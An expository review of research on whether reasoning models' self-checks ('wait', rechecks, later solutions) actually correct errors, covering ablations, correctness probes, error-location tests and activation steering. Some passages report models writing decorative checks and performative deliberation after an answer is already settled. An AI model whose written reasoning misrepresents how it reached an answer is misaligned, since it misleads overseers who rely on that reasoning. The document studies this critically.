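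Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% corrected it. According to the paper's text, 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens came after the first answer, depending on the model, although the averages in its results table imply 15% to 41%. That extra text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

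The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's data.

| Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in wrong answers | Tokens spent after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 4 | 27 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 3 | 23 |
| AMC | 96.4 | 95.8 | −17 | 35 |
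| OlympiadBench | 78.4 | 82.6 | 19 | 32 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 67 | 49 |

The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. R1-0528 stated an answer 6.3 times per response on MATH-500 and 3.0 times on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues think this suggests that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But in the table, reflection removed two thirds of the wrong answers on MATH-500 and almost none on the two AIME exams. The loss on the AMC is about two responses out of 332.

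The MATH-500 result may be partly an artefact of the extraction. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the program will usually mark that value wrong, and the real answer that follows will look like a correction. Reviewers rejected about 6% of the extracted answers, while only 4.8% of R1-0528's first answers on MATH-500 counted as wrong. To find out how many corrections were real, people would have to read the apparent corrections rather than a random sample of extractions.

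### What a perfect checker would do

Suppose a model gets 90% of its first answers right and states an answer five times in each response, so there are four reflections after the first answer. If the model checked its work perfectly, it would correct every wrong answer at the first reflection and confirm the answer at every other reflection. Over 100 responses, it would make 10 corrections in 400 reflections. That means 2.5% of its reflections would be corrective, a share similar to that of the models Kang and colleagues studied.

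An excellent checker and a useless one can therefore both produce a high share of confirmatory reflections. The share depends mainly on how often the first answer is right and how many times the model repeats it. The informative figures are the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects and the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones, because these determine how accuracy changes after a second look.

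The first and final accuracies give a rough estimate of these rates. Averaged over the five tests, reflection reduced the number of wrong answers by 7% to 19%, depending on the model, leaving most errors in place. These percentages are net, so the share of wrong answers corrected was somewhat higher wherever reflection also made right answers wrong.

A few points of accuracy can still be worth having. Reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.5 points, which cut its error rate by nearly a fifth, from 18.8% to 15.3%. It used 29% of the model's tokens. A comparison with majority voting at equal compute, like Mirzaei's, would show whether those tokens could have been put to better use.

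A model's self-checking is unreliable when it confirms wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its check confirms all of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An answer that passes the check is then right 91.4% of the time. The check improves the model's output a little, but seeing an answer pass gives a reader hardly any more reason to believe it.

### Training on more reflection

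Models improve when they are trained on long chains of thought that contain a lot of reflection, so Kang and colleagues investigated what the reflection contributes. They collected chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended with the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each chain off at each of its first six answers and had the model that wrote it produce a conclusion from that point. Fewer than 0.5% of the conclusions differed from the answer at the cut.

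This produced six sets of training examples for each source model, and the researchers reduced every set to 28 million tokens. Chains cut at the first answer are shorter, so that set covered 6,754 problems, compared with 3,405 for the set cut at the sixth answer. The researchers then fine-tuned two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set.

Training on the Qwen3-8B chains of thought with the most reflection led to accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models used an extra 5,636 tokens per response on reflection. With DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, the gain was 3.8 points, 1.15 of them from corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples show a model several ways to solve the same problem, and that this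 variety helps it get the first answer right.

The experiment is a weak test of whether models can learn self-correction from examples. Every chain of thought already had the right answer at the first cut, so none showed a wrong first answer being corrected. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they had two Qwen3-8B responses, one containing a correction and one containing only confirmations of a right answer. They varied the share of problems for which they used the corrective response from 0% to 100%.

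The mixture made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points. Kumar and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, using other methods, also found that imitating corrections doesn't teach a model to correct more of its own mistakes.

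Reinforcement learning also seemed to improve accuracy mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, and the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This matches what Kumar and colleagues found in their early attempts with a plain reward.

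### Changes of approach and wrong answers

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also studies reflection, using more than a million responses to compare those in which the model changes its approach with those in which it doesn't. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and saved copies throughout training. At each stage, the models attempted MATH-500, and the smallest one also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car.

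GPT-4o labeled shifts, which are places where a response contained a cue such as "wait" and then changed strategy. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all responses and did not become more common as training went on. The method misses strategy changes made without a verbal cue, and the previous experiments on "wait" suggest that some models routinely make such changes.

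For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports that 2.57% of responses with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of responses without one. This comparison is misleading because it pools the three kinds of task. The model shifted in 14.3% of its Rush Hour responses and solved almost none of those puzzles, with or without a shift. Rush Hour accounts for 83% of all the shifts, so the 2.57% mostly reflects the difficulty of those puzzles.

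The results for mathematics alone are more useful. The smallest model was right in 14.4% of responses with a shift and 32.7% of those without. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-7B (28.2% with a shift and 66.1% without) and similar for Llama 3.1 8B (28.2% and 45.7%). Shifts were rare in all three models, occurring in 1.5% to 5.0% of responses.

Even these figures exaggerate any harm, because a model is more likely to change its approach on a hard problem. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for this with a regression comparing attempts at the same problem. For the smallest model, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. On crosswords, responses with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate before the adjustment but only 3.3 points more accurate afterwards, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference. Among the 20% of mathematics responses where the model was least certain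 of its next words, the adjusted effect was also indistinguishable from zero.

The regression can't remove the bias that also affected Liu and colleagues' comparison, because the model may change its approach mostly in attempts that are already going badly. To avoid this bias, researchers would need to continue the same half-written response with and without the shift in approach and compare the results.

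The paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1 are too inconsistent to be of much use. One table gives a shift rate of 4.96% on MATH-500, while the text gives rates of 0.00% to 0.25% for the same model and test, depending on how random the sampling was. The table also gives R1 an accuracy of 54.3% in responses without a shift, far below the 98.4% that the updated R1 reached on the same test in Kang and colleagues' experiment. The other models are a limited guide to reasoning models, since they were trained for at most 1,000 steps. The smallest improved only from 31% to 35% on MATH-500.

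d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried prompting the smallest model to reconsider. They queried it a second time with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been uncertain. Simply answering again from scratch would have left the average at about 32.2%, so the second query did add something. A neutral instruction to keep working would show whether the suggestion of an error mattered or only the additional text.

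Across 320,000 pairs of answers, the model changed 50,574 from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. That was 23.3% of the initially wrong answers and 22.8% of the initially right ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about 51% accuracy would become less accurate by reconsidering. The improvement is real for this model, but it isn't evidence that the model could distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

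### Repairs before the first full answer

Kang and colleagues count reflection only from the first complete answer onward. If a model writes "wait" partway through its reasoning, corrects a sign and then reaches the right answer, its first answer still counts as correct. Some of the improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore come from better checking before that answer.

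Liao, Chen and colleagues, in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, used a design that can detect such repairs. They stopped the model's chain of thought after the first step, had it answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it reached when it continued reasoning. In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output answered each of 60 AIME problems 64 times. They excluded problems that the model always or never solved, which left 38.

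The final answer was right 79.7% of the time when the early answer was right, and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong. Recovery from a wrong early answer was much less common on problems the model usually failed (14.0%) than on those it usually solved (63.9%). Liao and colleagues emphasise the 40-point gap and argue that people have overestimated self-correction. But 39.7% is also far higher than the recovery rates researchers find after the first full answer.

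Not all of these recoveries are corrections. An opening step may contain no mistake but end too early to determine the answer, in which case the later steps finish the work rather than repair it. The figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on corrections. To separate the two cases, annotators would need to mark whether the opening step contained an error.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues planted an error at the start of the model's chain of thought. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the remaining mentions of it by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and had the model continue. Across seven models, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 85.8%, compared with 71.4% to 100% after an unaltered opening. Larger models generally recovered better, although a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 64.4% and a 7-billion-parameter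 model from the same family only 28.5%. As in other tests with planted errors, the mistake may have been easier to notice than one of the model's own, because the rest of the solution still led to the right number.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied checks of intermediate results by having GPT-5 label the steps in chains of thought from four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of all steps. The labels distinguish rethinking, in which the model changes its strategy, from rechecking, in which it verifies something it has already derived. In Qwen3-8B's responses, about 40–58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and 85–95% of those rechecks found no error.

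Other data from Long and colleagues suggest that this estimate is uncertain. To build a predictor of useless checks, they had GPT-5 label another 10,000 rechecks, mostly from older competition problems. About 30% of these had identified an error or corrected a result, at least twice the share in the first analysis. The researchers used different problems and discarded cases that GPT-5 couldn't classify, and either choice could change the rate considerably.

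Checking can be useful even if the lower estimate is right. If a response contains 20 rechecks and 5% of them correct something, it contains one correction on average, and a single uncorrected error can ruin a long calculation. The usefulness of checking depends on how many of the wrong intermediate results the model catches. To measure this, someone has to mark every intermediate result as right or wrong, including the ones the model never rechecked. Researchers can also try to read the model's provisional answer from its internal activations before it has written one.

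### Errors that survive into later solutions

Reasoning models often write a complete solution and then solve the problem again, sometimes by another method. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that this seldom catches mistakes and that the first solution is usually the best. They compared first and later solutions by five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

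The paper's main table leaves out every case in which both the first and later solutions were right, but the text presents the table's percentages as rates for all wrong or all right first solutions. A recalculation from the table shows that later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of the wrong first ones. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right for every model and test. The table can't be used to calculate what share of right first solutions the models changed to wrong ones, because that requires the omitted cases.

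To explain why errors persist, Jiang and colleagues had language models identify the mistakes in each response and link each one to the earlier mistake that led to it. They then corrected selected mistakes in responses by Qwen3-8B. When they corrected a later mistake but left its source in the text, the source soon led to another mistake in 84% of cases. Correcting the original mistake reduced the number of errors that followed from it by 58%. A check that corrects only the most recent mistake is therefore likely to leave its source in place.

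They also inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error early in its work. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model made a true correction 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases, it changed the wording but kept the same faulty reasoning, which the paper calls fake correction. When the prompt came during later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2%, the model rejected or ignored the prompt in another 31.1% of cases, and true corrections almost disappeared. The model had been told that something was wrong, so its failures can't all be failures of detection.

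Jiang and colleagues' evidence that later solutions are less reliable has the same weakness as the comparison of responses with and without shifts. When they restarted correct solutions partway through, first solutions ended in a wrong answer 0.7% of the time and later ones about 18%. But a model probably writes a third or fourth solution mostly when a problem is hard for it. The paper averages each figure over the problems with that many solutions, so the groups differ in difficulty. A fair test would use only problems that have all four solutions.

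In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what models do when they check a finished answer. They sorted 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's mathematical work into 17 categories. People labelled 9,841 of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest, using instructions the researchers had tuned to match the human labels. The categories separate simple monitoring, such as recalculating a value, from working out why something went wrong and from changing strategy as a result.

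Most reflection was simple monitoring. In a rarer case, R1 found that a quadrilateral was supposed to have an area of 288, although the triangle containing it had an area of only 81. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from the code for the problem's diagram, which was not drawn to scale, and started again without them. More often, a model started again without identifying why its previous attempt had failed.

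When R1 checked answers it had already given, it corrected only five wrong ones, all through formatting changes. The reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. Failing to correct wrong answers is stronger evidence of poor checking than a high share of confirmations, because it concerns the answers that needed correction.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off each response after the first wrong answer and gave the model instructions and examples for a fuller kind of reflection, which involved looking for the cause of the error, considering what would have happened under other choices and adjusting its strategy. This led to the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

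The models could repair most of these failures, but the result doesn't show that the fuller reflection was responsible. A model that fails a problem once may succeed on another try. If the models normally solved such problems half the time, a plain retry would have fixed about 31 of the 62 failures. Chen and colleagues don't report how a plain retry performed. They also gave the instructions only after wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same instructions would have changed to wrong ones. A better experiment would include both right and wrong answers and compare the fuller instructions with a plain retry and a simple request to check.

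Newer models may also check more effectively. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model that wrote about three times as many steps per response. Self-monitoring made up a larger share of its right responses than of its wrong ones, which was not true of the earlier models. It still rarely looked for the cause of an error. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that results for R1 and QwQ may not apply to their successors.

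### Taking the checks away

The most direct way to test whether reflection helps is to prevent it and see how accuracy changes. Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, using a small detector that ended the chain of thought as soon as the model reached an answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means it made a quarter more errors. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points by which its final answers had been more accurate than its first ones, so the two methods give consistent results.

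A second version predicted from the problem alone whether reflection was likely to help and, if so, let the model continue until its third answer. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Kang and colleagues present this as an efficient trade, and for many uses it is, but the drop in accuracy also means that the mostly confirmatory text was preventing a noticeable number of errors.

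Long and colleagues tried to stop models from rechecking their work, without interfering with changes of strategy. Each time one of three models began to recheck something, their program inserted a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking". Responses became 11–13% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The size of the effect is uncertain. The models sometimes started checking again anyway, which would make checks look less useful than they are. But the inserted sentence also implied that the result was right, which may have lowered accuracy by misleading the model when the result was wrong.

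They then suppressed rechecks selectively. For each new recheck, the program found 30 similar ones in the collection of 10,000 and intervened only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Accuracy now changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points on average, while responses were still 8–9% shorter. A simple search for similar calculations was enough to identify many unnecessary checks, evidently of things the models nearly always got right.

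Jiang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they discarded later solutions. Across seven models and five tests, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, and the number of tokens fell by 30% to 64%. This result doesn't fit well with their claim that later solutions do more harm than good, since removing them should then have raised accuracy. It is easier to reconcile with the losses that Kang and colleagues measured, because Jiang and colleagues did not stop the model at its first answer. Every two steps, they asked for an answer in four different wordings, with 12 samples for each, and stopped only when the answers agreed. By then, the model may already have made any correction it was going to make.

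The limit of 16,000 tokens per response may also have hidden some of the benefit of longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 12,490 tokens on AIME 2025 without early stopping, so some of its responses probably hit the limit before giving an answer. Stopping early would let those responses give an answer, which could offset losses elsewhere.

None of these interventions measures how well reflection separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could measure this by copying a response at the moment the model begins to reflect. They would let some copies continue normally and insert a neutral phrase in the others to move the model on to its next step, with the same length limit for all. Because the copies share the same problem and preceding text, neither difficulty nor a bad start could explain a difference between them. If the researchers also recorded whether the work was right when copied,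 they could calculate how many errors reflection corrected and how many right results it made wrong.

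## Whether written checks match what the model computes

A model may have in effect settled on its answer before it writes "wait", and the check that follows may have no influence. Comparing answers before and after reflection can't reveal either, so researchers read the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes a token. They also change parts of the text and see whether the answer changes.

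### Training a probe for correctness

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations without changing the model. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a chain of thought was correct.

They collected chains of thought from QwQ-32B and from five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. A program cut each chain wherever a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively" opened a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash then looked for an answer in each piece and compared any it found with the answer key. The researchers joined pieces without an answer to a neighbouring piece that had one. For each resulting piece, they stored the last layer's activations at the final token as a vector, e, and a label of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a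 wrong one.

The simplest probe calculates

p = σ(w·e + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The researchers also tried probes with an extra layer, but many of the best were of this simple kind. Each probe learned from solutions to at most 1,000 problems.

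The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic problems.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The MATH probe scored a random right answer higher than a random wrong one 84% of the time. The best result was above 90%, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. Probes for mathematics did much worse on logic problems.

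Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a probe gives and the share of answers that are right. The MATH probe was off by 3 percentage points on MATH, but the three probes in the table were off by 25 to 31 points on answers to AIME problems. A probe can therefore rank answers fairly well on a new test and still give misleading probabilities.

The probes could partly predict correctness before the model had written the answer. On MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at the end. But a probe that always predicted "right" would have been about 77% accurate, because that share of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

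The early signal may instead reflect how easy the problem is. A model usually gets easy problems right, so a probe that only recognised easy problems would also have an AUROC well above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' scores pool answers to different problems, so they don't rule this out. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

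To test whether models use this information, Zhang and colleagues ended the chain of thought at the first answer whose probability exceeded a threshold. Without early stopping, the Llama model scored 88.6% on MATH. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers with a similar number of tokens.

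Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. The savings from stopping early show that the model kept checking answers after its activations already indicated they were probably right. The experiment provides less evidence about errors, because stopping early never raised accuracy above 88.6% and nobody tested whether a warning at a wrong answer would have helped the model find the right one. The probe also had an advantage over the model, because it had learned from labels based on the answer key. The rest of the network may be unable to use information that a probe can find in the activations.

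A probe on an ordinary Llama model did much worse. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

### The same error in two places

Another way to tell whether a model fails to use what it knows is to show it the same error in different places. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open non-reasoning models this way. In one version, the error was in the model's own unfinished response, which the model then continued. In the other, the identical text was in the user's message. A model explained that 1 + 1 is 2, not 3, when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own response.

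Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K problems with an error that GPT-4.1 had written into the solution, and 448 problems with errors that language models had really made. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is 0% if the error's location makes no difference and 100% if the model never recovers from an error in its own response. The average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

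Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output solved 91.6% of the altered GSM8K problems when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's. But the 8-billion-parameter version did worse on the trivial questions, answering 46.2% correctly after its own error and 90.6% after the user's, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 49%.

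Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning collections, the median example had no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections of reasoning models' output the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its average blind spot from 90% to 22%. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that imitating corrections didn't teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Tsui tested planted errors, and Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned model also improved at correcting mistakes other than its current ones.

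The results were much weaker for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui notes that this is a lower bound on how many errors a model could have caught, but changing the apparent source still left about nine in ten uncorrected. The 64.5% figure therefore shows that models treat the same text differently depending on where it appears, but it doesn't estimate how many of their real mistakes they could correct.

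### Adding "wait" and holding it back

Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's response reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. Adding "But" or "However" helped less. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after an error in the model's own response, averaged over the three sets of problems. The Qwen3 models can work with or without a long chain of thought, so their last column shows results for the same model in its reasoning mode.

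| Model | Unaided | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The word "Wait" brought most of these models close to their reasoning versions at correcting errors, so they must already have been able to correct them. But "Wait" hints that something is wrong, and every response in the test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often the word would have led models to replace right answers with wrong ones.

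Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and adding "Wait" corrects three quarters of its wrong answers, roughly Qwen3-32B's gain in the table. Adding the word to every response would then raise accuracy if it turned fewer than about 4% of the right answers wrong. If it corrected only a tenth of the wrong answers, which may be more realistic for a model's own mistakes, the limit would be about 0.5%.

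Experiments that discourage checking have found smaller effects than Tsui's. Interrupting rechecks lowered the accuracy of Long and colleagues' models by a few points at most, and Kou and colleagues' small model became more accurate as it stopped writing "wait". This difference makes sense because Tsui added the word exactly where an ordinary model would have accepted a mistake, whereas a reasoning model that is stopped from checking once can often catch the error later or express its doubt in other words.

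### Changing the role or the session

The blind spot suggests that a model processes text differently when it seems to be the author. Tsui looked for this difference in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of each error, Tsui took the activations from the version where the error was the model's, subtracted those from the version where it was the user's, and averaged the differences. This average is a direction, or pattern of change across the activations, that accompanies the switch from user to model.

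Tsui then steered the models by altering their activations as they ran. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error made both models correct more of their own errors, while random shifts of the same size generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

If role matters this much, a model should review its work better in a new session, where the work appears as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors the model found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. All figures are percentages.

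| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, work and original instructions | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Review in a new session did clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance (p = 0.26). The paper's first version claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later withdrew most of that claim, partly because the first version had tested only one of three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review after finding that 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file.

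The third row is also evidence that a new session doesn't help by itself. That review was done in a new session too, but it scored lower than the single review in the original session. The absolute scores are less informative, because reporting a real flaw that Song hadn't planted counted as a false report. Jin and colleagues' models also favoured their own mistakes in new sessions, so removing the signs of authorship is not enough to prevent this bias.

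### Checks that don't affect the answer

A check can also appear in the chain of thought without affecting the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence influences the answer in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* They changed the numbers in a sentence by up to 3 in either direction, then added "The final result is" and recorded the probability of the model's original answer. If the probability barely changed, the sentence had little influence.

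This simple test would underrate a good check, because the earlier work still supports the answer when the check is damaged. The researchers therefore repeated it with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well. If C is the earlier work, s the sentence being tested and y the original answer, and a prime (′) marks an altered version, the two effects are

necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

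sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

The true-thinking score is the average of the absolute values of necessity and sufficiency. Suppose that damaging a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier work is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when the earlier work is also damaged. Necessity is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.50, so the score is 0.255. Testing only necessity would have made the check look useless.

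Most sentences scored very low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, the mean score on AIME problems was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of sentences scored above 0.7. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call self-verification steps that score below 0.005 decorative. About 12% of the Qwen model's self-verification steps fell below that threshold, as did 21% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron.

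In one example, the model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", recalculates the expression to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. A revised version of the paper covers eleven models, the largest with a trillion parameters. In one of its examples, Nemotron3-Nano checks a trigonometric identity, and changing the numbers in the check moved the probability of the answer by less than a hundred-billionth.

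These results are good evidence that some checks have no direct effect on the answer, but they don't show that most checks have no influence. By the 0.005 threshold, 79% to 88% of the self-verification steps had at least some influence, though it was often slight. The measure can also miss influence in two ways. First, the model must answer immediately after the sentence, so the score leaves out the effect of anything the sentence would have led it to write next. A remark such as "let me check that" would normally help by leading the model to do the check. Second, if a check states the same result in three sentences, altering one leaves the other two intact, so each sentence can score low even though the check as a whole matters.

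### Making a model use its own check

Zhao, Sun and colleagues tried to change how much a model relies on a given step. They averaged the activations of sentences that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for sentences that scored 0. This gave a direction they could add to any sentence's activations.

In the first test, researchers took cases in which a model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and steered it to attend more to that step. At the most effective layer for each model, this led Qwen into the planted error in 55.0% of cases on AMC problems, compared with 4.0% for a random direction. Llama was harder to influence, with rates of 17.6% and 3.5%. The second test steered in the opposite direction to make a model ignore a step that had misled it. This restored the right answer in 55.7% of Qwen's cases, but a random direction did so in 26.9%. For Nemotron on AIME,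 the figures were 91.2% and 76.5%. Disturbing the activations in almost any way often removed the influence of a bad step, so the first test is stronger evidence that the specific direction matters.

The researchers then steered decorative checks. One question asks for the smallest possible average of four distinct positive even integers, which is 20/4, or 5. When the researchers altered the numbers in the model's earlier steps, it answered 6, even though a later check contradicted this. When they also steered the check, it answered 5. In cases where a model had ignored a correct check, the best steering settings restored the right answer about 51% of the time.

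This shows that the written check often contained what the model needed. But unsteered accuracy in these cases was zero by design, so a disturbance that only broke the influence of the altered work could also have raised it. The cases are also artificial, since a model rarely writes a correct check after a page of randomly altered numbers.

### Answers that are settled early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

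At each point in the chain of thought, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways. A probe read the activations, a second method cut the text off and made the model choose at once, and a third had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report whether the model had indicated an answer. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the main probe combined tokens, giving some more weight than others. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' probes, it predicted which option the model would choose, whether or not that option was right.

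On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer often predicted R1's final choice from the start, long before the text revealed it. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. From the beginning, the probe gave more than 90% probability to the same option. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

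To measure it, they compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the response. For R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where both accuracies rose gradually together. The gap between the benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller models took longer to settle on an answer, even on MMLU-Redux, the easier test. R1 therefore seems to have used the text to work out many of its answers to hard questions, while on easy ones it often wrote out a deliberation after settling on an answer.

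### How reflection relates to doubt

Boppana and colleagues then asked whether R1 also wrote reflective passages when its confidence in an answer was high. They used Gemini to mark reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions. In 215 of these responses, the probe assigned one option a probability of at least 90% throughout.

Reflective passages made up 2.0% of the steps in these confident responses and 4.5% in the others. According to the abstract, such passages appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large changes of belief, but this comparison doesn't support that wording. If responses in both groups had the same number of steps, about 24% of all reflective passages would fall in the confident ones. Reflection was a little over twice as common when the model was less certain, so it is some evidence of doubt, but any particular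 "wait" may not reflect real uncertainty.

The timing was even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration within ten steps of a sudden change in the probe's prediction as at other times. That didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b the reconsideration tended to come before the change. The pattern also depended on how large a change the researchers required and how many steps around it they included.

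In one response, reflection corrected a mistake. The question was what a print command without brackets outputs in Python 3. R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2, where such a command works, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. R1's text then pointed out the version number, and both the text's answer and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 90% would have prevented this correction. Across MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a few of the answers cut short must have needed the extra text.

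In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues found that R1's text contributed more on difficult questions. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues found about as many low-scoring sentences on AIME as on easier mathematics. These findings can both be true, because the whole chain of thought can be essential even if few of its sentences are. A long solution repeats many of its results, so altering one sentence often leaves the same number available elsewhere. The models also differed greatly in size, and nobody has applied both methods to the same responses.

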